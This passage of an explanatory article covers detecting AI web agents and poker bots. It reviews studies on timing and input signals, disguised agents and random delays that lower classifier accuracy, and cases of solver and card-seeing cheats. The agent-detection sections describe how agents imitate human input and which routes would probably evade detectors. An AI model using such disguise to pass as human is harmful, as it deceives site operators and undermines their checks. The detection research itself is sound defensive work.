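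Most of the signal came from timing, especially how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the model took to start. Some of these timing differences may reflect server speed rather than the model's reasoning. The classifier still did well when the researchers changed the serving software for three models, but they didn't vary the type of processor or its location. When they retrained the classifier on sessions with random delays, it relied more on where the clicks landed and which keys and links the model used. Those choices are probably the closest the five studies come to evidence of a model's reasoning.

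Even these habits depend on the tool. In a test with six models and two harnesses, the classifier scored about 0.8 when trained and tested on the same harness, but between 0.10 and 0.21 when trained on one and tested on the other. Guessing would have scored 0.17. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy. With all 14 models, training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, cut the score to below 0.30. A site could train a classifier to recognise models, but it would need examples of each model and harness on its own pages, and a match would identify the model rather than its operator. The study included no human sessions, so it can't show that these habits separate agents from people.

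Much of the evidence in the five studies would therefore change with the agent's set-up:

| Signal | Where it comes from | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor cores, fonts, screen size | The computer running the browser | Running the agent on another computer |
| Clicks without pointer movement | The automation tool | A tool that delivers input differently |
| Text that appears all at once | The automation tool | An update or a different instruction |
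| Length and variation of pauses | The model, its servers and the tool | A faster model or faster servers |
| Where the agent clicks and which links it follows | The model, the tool and the task | A new model or different instructions |

Some of these changes have already happened. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude for Chrome filled in text fields without keystrokes by default, and ChatGPT Agent pasted. The versions of Claude and ChatGPT that Kang and colleagues tested typed character by character, with around 40 to 70 key presses. Skyvern did the reverse, producing keystrokes in the first study and none in the second. The difference between the Claude results isn't surprising, because Claude for Chrome is a browser extension and Kang and colleagues tested Claude's separate computer-use system. But a site that had concluded in May that Claude doesn't type would have been wrong about another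 version of Claude in June.

### Agents that try to look human

Most of these results come from agents that were not hiding, much like Matt Mazur's poker bot, which ran for months without trying to move the pointer like a person. Wang and colleagues tested no disguised agents. Kang and colleagues discussed the drawbacks of disguising an agent but left testing them for later.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a disguised agent in 1,274 sessions. It imitated human pointer paths and timing with increasing realism, and the most realistic version reused recordings of real people. The classifiers caught every session because the agent still sent its clicks and scrolls through Playwright. The researchers expect that agents using another input route would probably evade the detector, but they didn't test any. They report 22,990 predictions without a missed agent, but this total counts each of 2,299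 sessions ten times, and 1,025 of those sessions were undisguised and came from the same pool as the training data.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), a stress test of bot defences, uses separate models to imitate human typing and pointer movement, each with its own timing. A detector's perfect score against one kind of imitation is weak evidence that it will catch another.

Disguises can also backfire. Fayolle and colleagues found that the built-in stealth modes of two agents, Crawl4AI and Browser Use, made both more suspicious to a CAPTCHA service that scores visitors in the background. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some browser properties but not others, leaving combinations the researchers rarely saw in human browsing. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with a poor reputation. These failures look fixable. The two most successful agents in the study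 got through and had no advertised stealth mode.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to hide which model was at work, not to make it look human. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of that accuracy. Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure had a similar effect. On one shopping task, the classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. In the 2009 study of Ragnarok Online bots, random delays weakened one timing test, but another still worked.

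Retraining was easy in these experiments because the researchers knew which sessions came from which model. Operators of a live website lack this information, so they will probably record a successfully disguised agent as a human visitor, and may then use its session as an example of human behaviour. Similarly, PokerStars' detection figure for "all bots" couldn't include bots the company never identified.

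New models can be hard to identify as new, even when they don't disguise their behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their classifier could detect that a session came from a model missing from its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its best score was 0.84. It did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks for Seed-2.0-Lite, the model it had recognised most easily when trained on all 14 models.

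### The people behind the human scores

Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 9.5 percent would match that result about one time in twenty, assuming the people are independent (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even if Wang and colleagues' combined classifier had made no mistakes on any of the 56 students, the same calculation would only rule out rates above about 5 percent. At 5 percent, a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day would wrongly flag 5,000 of them. The true rates may be far lower, but confirming that would take larger samples.

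The students' sessions are not fully independent either, because each student did several tasks. A random split into training and test data would put sessions from the same person on both sides, and the classifier could then do well partly because it had been trained on that person's typing.

The human samples also had little variety. Wang and colleagues recruited undergraduates at one university. Kang and colleagues' participants all used the same laptop, which removes differences between devices, such as a mouse and a trackpad. Fayolle and colleagues collected their human data from themselves. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), whose own dataset is minimal, notes that reliable passive detection generally needs large, diverse and representative data, which may favour companies that see a lot of web traffic.

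Choudhary and colleagues had by far the most human sessions, but these came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who neither typed nor scrolled. To check whether this had made detection too easy, the researchers removed the features tied to typing and scrolling, and the classifiers still caught every agent. Differences in recording could also have helped the classifiers. The human sessions came from a public dataset, while the researchers recorded the agent sessions themselves, and the number of pointer events per second can depend on how the recording software samples the pointer.

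None of the studies reports a test on people who use a screen reader, voice control or a keyboard without a mouse. This is a serious gap, because these people routinely produce some of the strongest signs of an agent. Someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no pointer path to a button. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, and so can the password managers and autofill tools that many other people use. A detector trained on input from students with a mouse and keyboard could flag all of these users.

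Poker sites have a similar problem with honest regulars who use keyboard shortcuts, but they can compare a suspicious player with thousands of that player's earlier decisions. A shop may have only a few dozen events from a first-time visitor. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, the average score for identifying the model was 0.27 after 10 events and 0.72 after 100. If the shop blocks a real customer on such evidence, the customer will probably go elsewhere, and the shop may never discover its mistake.

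## Patterns of play that reveal bot accounts

A poker site stores thousands of decisions for each regular player, so it can also compare accounts. An operator with a working bot has good reason to run it on more than one account. Those accounts all choose their actions by the same rules, so after enough hands their statistics are nearly the same. A site can look for this similarity no matter how well the bot plays or how naturally it clicks.

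### How hand histories become a profile

Tracking software stores hand histories and counts what each player does. Most of its statistics divide how often a player did something by how often they had the chance. The two best known are VPIP, the percentage of hands in which a player voluntarily puts money in the pot, and PFR, the percentage in which they raise before the first shared cards are dealt. Every such raise also counts towards VPIP, so PFR can never exceed VPIP. An account with a VPIP of 25 and a PFR of 19 plays a quarter of its hands and raises with about three quarters of those.

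Other statistics cover much narrower situations. Slides from a poker course on MIT OpenCourseWare mention one called "Fold to Raise After F CBet in 3Bet+ Pot". It measures how often a player folds after making the last re-raise before the first shared cards, betting again once those cards came, and then being raised by an opponent.

Here is an invented example with three accounts. A and B run the same program, and C is a person.

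| Statistic (percent) | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPIP | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| PFR | 19.1 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Folds to a re-raise before the first shared cards | 61 | 59 | 48 |
| Average bet as a share of the pot | 67 | 66 | 52 |
| Gives up a bluff after one call | 100 | 100 | 62 |

On VPIP and PFR, the person is closer to A than A's own copy is. The other three rows separate them. To compare whole profiles, an analyst can treat each one as a point in space and compute the Euclidean distance between two points,

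*d* = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …],

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two accounts' values for the first statistic, and so on. A is 2.3 from B and 43 from C.

Players can detect bot accounts themselves if they have enough hand histories. *How to profit from online poker bots*, a TechRadar feature, describes a player called Trebek who used PokerTracker, a tracking program, to record several weeks of games. He was looking for weak opponents, but found three accounts that matched on dozens of statistics.

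A site has better data than Trebek did, including folded hole cards, so it can compare how two accounts play a particular hand, such as a pair of eights after one raise. It can also compare behavior outside the hands themselves, such as when the accounts play and what stakes they choose.

### Sampling error

An account's VPIP after 1,000 hands is only an estimate of how often it would play over the long run, because the cards vary. If the true rate is *p* and the account has played *n* hands, the standard error is

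√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

For a true VPIP of 25 percent, that gives:

| Hands per account | Standard error of VPIP (points) | Standard error of the gap between two copies (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Ten times as many hands reduce the error by a factor of only about three. The figures in the last column are larger because both accounts' estimates contain error, which multiplies the standard error by √2.

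A site therefore can't insist on an exact match. To catch 95 percent of true copies with 10,000 hands each, it has to accept VPIP gaps of up to 1.2 points. But if honest players' true VPIPs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure), about 8 percent of honest pairs would also be that close. With only 1,000 hands each, the site has to accept gaps of up to 3.8 points, which would include about 26 percent of honest pairs.

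Statistics for rare situations are much less precise. If a situation comes up once in 200 hands, an account with 10,000 hands has faced it only 50 times. If the account folds about half the time, the standard error of that rate is 7 percentage points.

### Five billion pairs

A site that searches for near-copies by comparing every pair of its *N* accounts makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 accounts. If each innocent pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the search will turn up about 5,000 innocent pairs. A security analyst who looks at only one of them may conclude that a one-in-a-million match can't be chance.

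Requiring a match on several measures helps, as long as the measures are reasonably independent. Suppose each one matches by chance in one innocent pair out of ten, which is close to the figure for VPIP above:

| Measures that must all match | Chance for an innocent pair | Innocent pairs expected among 5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 500 million |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.5 |

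Poker statistics aren't independent, though. Someone who plays few hands also tends to raise with few, and a cautious player is often cautious in several situations. If each measure after the first matches one time in four among pairs that already agree on the earlier ones, ten measures leave about 1,900 innocent pairs, rather than the half a pair expected if the measures were independent. Requiring a match on every measure also misses bots. If each measure accepts 95 percent of true copies and the errors are independent, about 60 percent of them pass all ten. Measuring the overall distance between two accounts avoids this, since one unlucky measure no longer rules a pair out.

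The site doesn't have to guess how often innocent pairs match. It could take players it is confident are human, perhaps because they also play in live tournaments, and count the matches among them. There is no shortage of records. *Beyond Chance* (2015), a study of skill in online poker, used 456 million player-hand observations from real-money games at three stakes. (A player-hand is one player's part in one hand, so a hand with six players counts six times.)

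Rare situations can help reveal bots, even though the frequencies measured in them are imprecise. Players learn the common decisions from similar charts and courses, so two unrelated players may well make them the same way. Fewer people study what to do in an unusual spot, and a bot's programmer may have covered it with one crude rule. If an account folds 20 times out of 20 in such a spot, that is strong evidence, because a person who normally folds there 60 percent of the time would do the same in only about one in 27,000 sets of 20 decisions (0.6²⁰). So few decisions are enough only because the response is so extreme, and 12 folds out of 20 would be almost no evidence.

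Starting from a suspicion also cuts the number of comparisons. If a player has picked out one odd account, an analyst only needs to compare it with the other 99,999, and a one-in-a-million coincidence will produce a false match only about one time in ten. Larger groups of matching accounts are also harder to explain by chance. Any big search will turn up some scattered pairs, but ten accounts that all match one another probably have something in common.

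Accounts with similar profiles don't necessarily share software. Students of the same coach may play alike, and so may people who study the same solver. One person with two accounts may also have nearly the same profile on both. Having two accounts usually breaks the rules, but it doesn't involve a bot.

A 2007 case shows how hard it can be to tell from playing statistics whether accounts are bots. According to the blog post *Poker bot vs. gold farmers* (2007), a player analysed more than 300,000 hands from Full Tilt Poker and found four accounts whose statistics were alike "beyond three standard deviations". On a bell curve, a result at least that extreme in one direction happens about once in 740 tries. If the hands covered 300 regular players (the post gives no number), there would be 44,850 pairs of players, and about 60 of those pairs would match that closely by chance.

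The four accounts also played the same $1/$2 game but never against each other. An operator might arrange this because bots at the same table partly win each other's money and pay rake on it, but players who keep different hours wouldn't meet either. Full Tilt received the report in February, locked the accounts in April and had reactivated them by May 11. It may have cleared the players or been unable to prove the case. The post's title compares bots with gold farmers, people paid to do repetitive work in online games. Hired players following the same instructions could also produce four similar profiles.

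### The PokerStars ring of 2010

The evidence was much stronger in July 2010, when players exposed a ring of bots at PokerStars. *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!* (2010) recounts how a user called malloc posted on the Two Plus Two forum about three accounts that played alike and changed stakes after almost the same number of hands. Other users were unsure at first, and some looked for innocent explanations. PokerTableRatings, a website that collected the results of millions of online players, then searched its data and named ten accounts.

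One report on ten suspected poker bots listed 28 statistics for each account, including VPIP (how often a player voluntarily puts money in the pot) and the rates of raising and re-raising from different seats. It also used six of the statistics to calculate the Euclidean distance between one suspect and everyone who had played at least 100,000 hands in a single year at the $0.25/$0.50 tables. The other nine suspects were all within 2.39 of that account, while the nearest other player was 32.94 away.

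A distance of 2.39 is about what sampling error alone would produce between two copies of the same program. If the six statistics are percentages, each accurate to about 0.7 points, two copies would typically be 2.4 apart. That accuracy is plausible after 100,000 hands if some of the situations are fairly uncommon. The gap between 2.39 and 32.94 is even stronger evidence that the ten accounts were running one program. If they had been ordinary players who happened to share a popular style, there should have been other players at distances of 5, 10 or 20.

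Chance matches from making many comparisons were also fairly unlikely, because PokerTableRatings started from malloc's suspects and measured everyone against one account. It could still have picked six statistics that made the ten accounts look especially similar, but two other findings make that less of a worry.

The accounts moved between stakes together. They started at $1/$2, dropped to $0.50/$1 at about the same time, and then dropped to $0.25/$0.50. Forum members found this odd because the accounts were winning, and winning players don't usually move down. A shared coach could explain the similar VPIPs but probably wouldn't explain these moves.

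They also bet in the same peculiar way when an account was in the big blind, nobody had raised before the first shared cards, and the others then checked (passed without betting). The account always bet, either everything it had or a smaller amount as a bluff. If an opponent called or raised the smaller bet, the account folded to any further bet. An observant opponent could have exploited this by calling every small bet and betting again. A person losing money that way would probably adjust, and ten people would be unlikely to share the habit and all keep it.

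PokerStars closed the accounts on July 17, the day after the report. A representative said the site's own investigation had reached the same conclusion. The representative said the site had waited because it was looking for related accounts and didn't want to "spook" the operators. The delay upset players, who could see the bots still at the tables.

*Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (Dance, 2011) reports that PokerStars found the ten bots after a tip from Bryan Taylor, a professional player who had noticed three frequent opponents playing in suspiciously similar ways. The site returned more than $57,000 to players who had lost money to the bots, and later hired Taylor. PokerStars had more complete records than any customer, so it could presumably have found the similarity itself. It may not have been searching for such matches, or its search may have turned up so many chance matches that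 this one didn't stand out.

### QQPK, October 2026

The accusations at QQPK are on a much larger scale, with forum members naming 2,587 suspected bots. Card Player's *QQPK Poker Review for 2026* describes a mobile-first app that has operated in Asia since late 2024 and has recently drawn attention in Europe and North America. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) cites a report by the sports site Deadspin that QQPK holds a licence from Anjouan in the Comoros and first appeared on the industry's tracking databases in April.

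The forum investigators reviewed about 4.18 million hand histories from July 2 to October 2. They said they were not claiming proof that QQPK was involved, and asked for an independent security review. QQPK then permanently banned 724 accounts for unauthorised automated play and serious violations of its terms.

Three days after the bans, an anonymous analyst who posts as MTT Database Review published a far larger estimate. Over three months, the analyst had collected 3.78 million hand histories from QQPK tournaments, containing 24 million player-hands. By the analyst's count, bots played roughly 17.5 million of those player-hands, or 73 percent.

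| Who counted | Records | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QQPK | The site's own servers, which hold every hand | 724 banned |
| Two Plus Two investigators | About 4.18 million hand histories | 2,587 suspected |
| MTT Database Review | 3.78 million tournament hand histories | 11,469 named, about 12,000 estimated |

The counts differ partly because they measure different things. A site needs more evidence to ban someone than a forum needs to call an account suspicious, and some of the 724 accounts may have broken other rules. The two outside investigations covered similar numbers of hands, so their results probably differ mostly because they used different criteria for what counted as a bot. QQPK also has a financial reason to find fewer bots, since banning one means admitting that it played on the site and may lead to refunds.

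As a control, the analyst applied the same filters to a similarly sized database of PokerStars tournaments. The filters matched nobody, even with looser criteria. When the analyst loosened them significantly further, they matched three players, who looked like ordinary recreational players.

Coincidence is therefore a very poor explanation for the QQPK list. When a filter matches none of *n* independent people, we can be 95 percent confident that its false positive rate is below 3/*n*. If the PokerStars database had 20,000 players with enough hands (again an invented number), the rate would be below 0.015 percent. Among 20,000 honest players at QQPK, such a filter would wrongly flag at most three or so, compared with the 11,469 accounts on the list.

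The control run also rules out innocent explanations that apply equally to both sites. For example, people who register for a tournament but never show up all have the same profile, because the software folds every hand for them. PokerStars has such players too, so a filter that picked them out would have matched accounts there too.

But the calculation assumes that honest players play alike on both sites, and they may not. QQPK's players mostly come from Asian markets and use a mobile app, while PokerStars has a different clientele and different software. If the QQPK app offered preset bet sizes, for instance, thousands of honest users might bet the same amounts in the same situations. The analyst presumably also designed the filters after looking at QQPK's data. Filters built around one site's peculiarities would match few people elsewhere, whether those peculiarities come from bots or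 from the app. A better control group would be players on a similar Asian app, or QQPK players who could show that they were human.

The control run also doesn't show that PokerStars had no bots. The filters may have been specific to the programs they caught at QQPK. If so, they would have missed any other programs on PokerStars, and could have missed some at QQPK too. Nor does the run show who operated the accounts.

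The analyst also had some evidence from usernames. Hundreds of the 11,469 flagged accounts had names built on identical templates, which a person registering accounts in bulk might well use. The templates would mean less if QQPK suggests usernames to new customers, and they appear in only a small part of the list.

If 12,000 accounts played 17.5 million hands in three months, they averaged about 1,460 hands each, or around 16 a day. That is very little for software that doesn't tire. A site that reviewed only its busiest accounts, as Mazur thought PokerStars had done with him, would have missed most of these, unless a few of them played far more than the average. After 1,460 hands, the standard error of a 25 percent VPIP is about 1.1 points, so VPIP alone could not have identified these accounts. The filters must have used other measures, or traits so distinctive that they showed up in relatively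 few hands.

QQPK has not denied that there were bots on the site. In an investigation report, it promised $300,000 in remediation and said it would publish a fuller report on October 17, reproducing the analysis on its own server records. Those records could settle much of the disagreement, because QQPK can check whether accounts with matching play also share devices, addresses or payment methods. Mullan notes that nobody has independently verified the analyst's figures. The analyst published the account names so that others could check the work.

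Earlier lists by outsiders have had mixed results. In June 2025, a Two Plus Two user described how he had identified more than 130 suspected bots at WPT Global over four months, and the site eventually banned many of them (Brzozowski, 2025). But Americas Cardroom disputed a report that named 368 players. Its chief executive, Phil Nagy, said in a statement quoted on the website of the poker app Pokerrrr that Americas Cardroom had already reviewed all of them and cleared over half. Sites have an interest in clearing their customers, so neither case gives a reliable error rate for lists like the one from QQPK.

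Outsiders can run such checks only while they have access to records of the hands played. PokerTableRatings stopped collecting data from PokerStars after the poker site threatened legal action, according to Card Player's *Datamining Site Setback As Action Taken By PokerStars*. Deadspin similarly noted that GGPoker's ban on third-party software leaves few people other than the operator able to examine play there.

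### New accounts and individually tuned bots

A new account has no history to compare. A bot that plays 280 hands an hour across four tables needs about 36 hours to reach 10,000 hands, and it can win money from people the whole time. If the operator then abandons the account and opens another, the site has to start again. However, the site can save the profiles of bots it has banned and compare new accounts with those. Comparing 100 saved profiles with 100,000 accounts takes 10 million comparisons, instead of the roughly 5 billion needed to compare every account with every other. A one-in-a-million coincidence would therefore produce about ten innocent matches instead of 5,000. The site still has to wait for enough hands, and a new program won't match any saved profile.

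Spreading play over many accounts has a similar effect, giving the site less data on each account but more near-copies to find. Mazur called it the "easiest" way to keep a single account's volume from attracting attention, but thought the extra addresses and money transfers would put most people off. If the site can link the accounts in some other way, it can pool their hands, so that twenty accounts with 500 hands each are as informative as one account with 10,000.

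Bots that play differently from one another are a more basic problem, because the differences weaken the match between accounts. Random choices within one program don't help its operator much, since a program that bluffs at random 30 percent of the time will bluff at about that rate on every account. But buyers of the Holdem Poker Bot, which Shanky Technologies sold for $129 a year, could write their own playing profiles, so two customers could run the same program and play differently. Co-founder Brian Jetter told Dance that the company had sold 5,000 copies since early 2008.

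Full Tilt nevertheless banned more than 400 of Jetter's customers. Many may have used similar profiles, or the site may have found the software another way, such as by scanning players' computers. Full Tilt did not respond to Dance's questions, so the case doesn't show whether comparing playing styles would have caught them.

Varied bots have also become easier to make. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, language models wrote the code for poker bots. An operator who once had to buy a program or spend months writing one can now have a model produce several. These bots may still play alike, particularly if they all aim for solver-like play, but in that case they will also resemble the many humans who study with solvers.

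## Decisions that are too good: solver help and stolen cards

A person who follows a solver during a hand, or who can see an opponent's cards, can pass all the tests described so far, which leaves only the quality of their decisions as evidence. The site has to predict how well an honest player of the same ability would have done and check whether the difference is too large to be luck. It can't just flag its best players, because some players would do better than the rest even if everyone were honest.

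### Measuring the excess

Chapel, Botvich and Malone (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Cheating Detection in Online Games*, tried to do this using only the record of who beat whom. They gave each player a strength *π* and assumed that player *i* beats player *j* with probability

*πᵢ* / (*πᵢ* + *πⱼ*).

A player of strength 1 should therefore win a third of their games against opponents of strength 2. Over 90 games that is 30 wins, with a standard deviation of √(90 × ⅓ × ⅔), or about 4.5. The test divides the excess by this figure:

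*z* = (actual wins − expected wins) / standard deviation.

Someone who won 45 of the 90 games would have a *z* of about 3.4, which an honest player would reach roughly once in 2,000 tries.

This test assumes the site already knows each player's strength. If the site estimates strength from results, a player who has cheated since their first game looks strong. Chapel and colleagues therefore built a second test for people who cheat only against stronger opponents. It estimates each player's strength from an earlier tournament, then checks for an extra advantage that appears only in games against those opponents.

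They simulated both tests with three cheats in each group:

| Players in the group | Games between each pair | Cheats caught by the first test | Cheats caught by the second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 60.2% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 80 | 83.7% | 99.7% |

Neither test wrongly flagged more than 0.8 percent of honest players. The first test probably did worse in the small group because half of each cheater's opponents were also cheating, which cancelled some of the excess. The conditions favoured both tests, since the simulated games followed the formula the tests assumed. Chapel and colleagues suggest using such a result as one factor among several.

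Poker results contain far more luck. In six-player no-limit games, a standard deviation of about 90 big blinds per 100 hands is realistic. The number of hands a site needs to see an excess of *Δ* big blinds per 100 hands, at *z* standard errors, is 100 × (90*z*/*Δ*)². For *z* = 3:

| Excess over the honest win rate (big blinds per 100 hands) | Hands needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | About 290,000 |
| 20 | About 18,000 |
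| 50 | About 2,900 |

A solver that added 5 big blinds per 100 hands would double a strong professional's win rate and still be very hard to detect from the results. Even these figures assume the site knows the player's win rate without cheating. *Beyond Chance* found that the most profitable players in one period were substantially more likely to be among the most profitable in the next. A player's past results are therefore some guide to that rate, but only if the player wasn't already cheating.

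### Kenneth Regan's chess statistics

Chess has two advantages over poker here. Players have ratings, often earned in person under supervision, and programs called engines can judge every move. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, developed the best-known test that uses both.

An engine first values the available moves in each position. A statistical model, fitted to games by players of known rating, then estimates the probability *p* that a player with a given rating would choose the engine's favourite. The probability is high when there is only one sensible move and lower when several are nearly as good. Regan leaves out the opening moves, which players memorise, and positions where one side is already winning easily. If the player matched the engine *M* times, the excess in standard deviations is

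*z* = (*M* − Σ*p*) / √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a player made 250 such moves and the model expected 135 matches, with probabilities all around 54 percent. The standard deviation would be about 7.9. If the player matched 165 times, *z* would be 3.8, which happens by chance about once in 14,000 tries. (Moves in the same game aren't fully independent, so the true figure would be somewhat less impressive.)

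As with matching poker accounts, such a result means much less if it comes from searching everyone's games. Among 100,000 honest players, about seven would score as high.

The test is also poor at catching occasional help. Asking an engine about ten well-chosen moves out of 250 can decide several games, but it adds only about five matches with the engine's choices, or 0.6 standard deviations.

Results can look more suspicious than they are even when every player's rating is known. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik raised concerns about Hikaru Nakamura's winning streaks, including one of 45 wins and one draw in 46 online games. Chess.com supplied the records of seven top players for an independent analysis. *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2025) assessed the streaks by modelling win and draw probabilities from the players' ratings, allowing for correlation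 between games.

The chance of winning at least 45 of a given 46 games depends heavily on the opponents' strength. It is about one in 21 for someone with a 90 percent chance of winning each game, and about one in 2,300 for someone with an 80 percent chance. But a person who plays tens of thousands of games has many chances to produce such a run.

### Following a solver during a hand

A poker site can score decisions in a similar way. For each one, it uses a solver to calculate what every option is worth and records how much the player gave up by not choosing the best. Counting how often the player matched the solver would be cruder, because solvers often mix their actions. If a solver bets 60 percent of the time and checks 40 percent, the two options are usually worth the same, so a player who always bets has made no mistake in that hand. The site also learns nothing from easy folds, since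 nearly everyone gets them right.

The harder problem is that honest players who study with solvers also move closer to the solver's play, and the most diligent students get closest. An invented example shows where the site might still find a difference:

| Player | Average loss in common situations (big blinds per decision) | Average loss in rare situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual player | 0.30 | 0.45 |
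| Honest player who studies with a solver | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Player who follows a solver during hands | 0.03 | 0.04 |

In common situations, a player who has studied with a solver plays nearly the same as a cheat who consults one during the hand. The student does much worse after an odd bet size or with an unusual number of players in the pot, because nobody can study everything, while the cheat can still look up the answer. Measuring this gap requires a record of many hands. The comparison also misses someone who follows a chart, since charts mostly cover the common situations that honest players memorise.

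A log from the solver company can be much stronger evidence. Card Player reports that platforms now log solver queries and compare them with hand histories to distinguish help during a hand from study afterwards. Suppose a player faces a large bet at 20:14:31, someone looks up the same three shared cards at 20:14:36, and the player acts at 20:14:50. There are 22,100 possible sets of three shared cards, so an unrelated query would very rarely match that hand. Several such matches would be hard to explain innocently, regardless of the player's skill.

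The method depends on cooperation between poker sites and solver companies. ACR Poker, for example, says it works with the solver company GTO Wizard on security. The method can't detect help from a solver on the player's own computer or from a printed chart, because neither sends the solver company a query to log.

Sites have banned several high-profile professionals for using real-time assistance, according to Card Player. The sites rarely publish their evidence, so outsiders can't tell how many bans relied on the quality of play and how many on logs or confessions.

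### Why stolen cards stand out sooner

A superuser is easier to catch than a solver user, and the size of the winnings is only part of the reason. However good honest players are, their decisions can't depend on cards they haven't seen, except through clues such as the opponent's bets. In symbols, if *V* is everything the player could see and *H* is the opponent's hidden cards,

P(action | *V*, *H*) = P(action | *V*).

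This holds for both beginners and world champions, so the site no longer has to estimate the player's skill. Across similar situations, it can check whether the player calls more often when the opponent is bluffing.

Suppose a player whose hand can beat only a bluff faces a bet the size of the pot on the last card. Calling risks one pot to win two, so if the opponent bluffs exactly a third of the time, calling breaks even and is worth the same as folding. A player who calls half the time will then be right half the time (½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔), and no solver can improve the average result. Someone who sees the opponent's cards can be right every time. An honest player with this calling rate would make 20 correct decisions in a row about once in a million tries.

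A real test has to allow for how often each player calls, because someone who always folds would be right two-thirds of the time in this example. Honest players also notice clues that a site may leave out of *V*, such as how long an opponent took to bet. These clues give a good player a small advantage, but they don't bring anyone close to perfect knowledge.

Decision speed may also help expose cheats who can see their opponents' cards. PokerNews' *Are You as Fast as a Superuser?* describes a superuser who made correct decisions on the last card in under two seconds. Knowing the opponent's hand makes hard decisions easy, so a superuser doesn't slow down for them as other players normally do. Impatient honest players also act fast, but they make more mistakes.

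### UltimateBet and Absolute Poker

Players uncovered both big superuser cases of the 2000s from hand histories after complaining to the sites with little success. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyer Poker Pros Helped Solve Online Betting Scandals*, poker professional Serge Ravitch spent about ten hours a week studying a database of hands to learn opponents' habits. He and a former auditor examined an Absolute Poker account called Potripper, whose betting suggested that its owner could see face-down cards, and posted their findings online.

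Absolute Poker later acknowledged an internal security breach and refunded $1.6 million. It identified the cheat as a consultant with managerial responsibilities. The company fired the consultant but agreed to take no further action in exchange for a full explanation of how the cheating worked.

David Paredes had lost $70,000 at UltimateBet to an account called NioNio. He and another player found that NioNio hardly ever lost. That consistency is stronger evidence of cheating than a large total profit, because even a strong professional who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands finishes ahead in only about 55 percent of 500-hand sessions, assuming the same standard deviation of 90. Finishing ahead in 89 percent of them would require a win rate of about 50 big blinds per 100 hands.

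The players then found seven more suspicious accounts. UltimateBet concluded that former employees had altered the software to reveal players' cards, and it paid $6.1 million in refunds. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, its regulator, found "clear and convincing evidence" that Russ Hamilton, a former World Series of Poker champion, was mainly responsible. Hamilton's lawyer denied the allegations.

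Customers could do this without the site's records of hidden cards because the victims knew their own cards, which were the ones the superuser was looking at. Players who pooled their hand histories could check many of the suspect's decisions against cards that should have been secret.

### The malware scandal of 2026

In the 2026 case, the cheat attacked players' computers instead of the poker sites. Sofen (2026), in *Is a New Superuser Targeting High-Stakes Online Poker Players?*, reports that an anonymous security researcher posted the first public warning on September 29. The roughly 30 known targets had remote-access software on their computers that let the attacker see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. The researcher traced the activity back to 2024.

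Jurojin was one of the poker tools that carried the software. According to its statement, quoted by Sofen, an attacker intermittently replaced its updates for one group of users between June 2025 and June 2026. ITPro's *Maintain your poker face, but a Trojan is reading your cards* describes an earlier case in which malware hidden in poker aids sent cheats screenshots of their victims' hands.

A WIRED investigation published on October 29 estimated the losses at $1.5 million to $4 million, according to *The cheat in the car* (O'Sullivan, 2026). *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) adds that the compromised software may have reached more than 1,000 users, although the attacker activated the spying functions only against selected players.

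One victim, a professional whom WIRED calls Alex, found the remote-access program in September after an AI assistant flagged it. Alex reconstructed 11 sessions in which someone had apparently watched the screen. Alex had faced the same opponent in ten of them. How much this proves depends on how often the two normally met. If they shared a table in 20 percent of Alex's sessions, they would meet by chance in at least ten of 11 sessions about one time in a million. If they shared a table in 70 percent, which is possible because high-stakes poker has few players, it would happen about one time in nine.

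A site could also use the dates of the spying for a better test, comparing how the suspect played against Alex in watched and unwatched sessions. Skill and a good understanding of Alex's style would help the suspect in both, so they wouldn't explain calls that fitted Alex's hidden cards only in the watched sessions.

The size of a single loss is weaker evidence. Ignacio Moron's $60,000 loss in 15 minutes would be three full stacks in a game with a $200 big blind, and an honest opponent can occasionally win that much that fast. Schult (2026) writes in *High-Stakes Poker Community Accuse Paul Gregg Of Cheating* that seeing opponents' screens made it "virtually impossible to lose money". That is plausible over thousands of hands, but not over a few dozen, because the cheat still doesn't know which shared cards are coming.

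Some sites had received warnings. Richards reports that in September the poker coach Patrick Howard sent GGPoker a report that asked for further investigation of the "Paul Gregg" account but did not directly accuse the player. Patrick Leonard said that a group of around 100 players had raised suspicions with poker sites years earlier.

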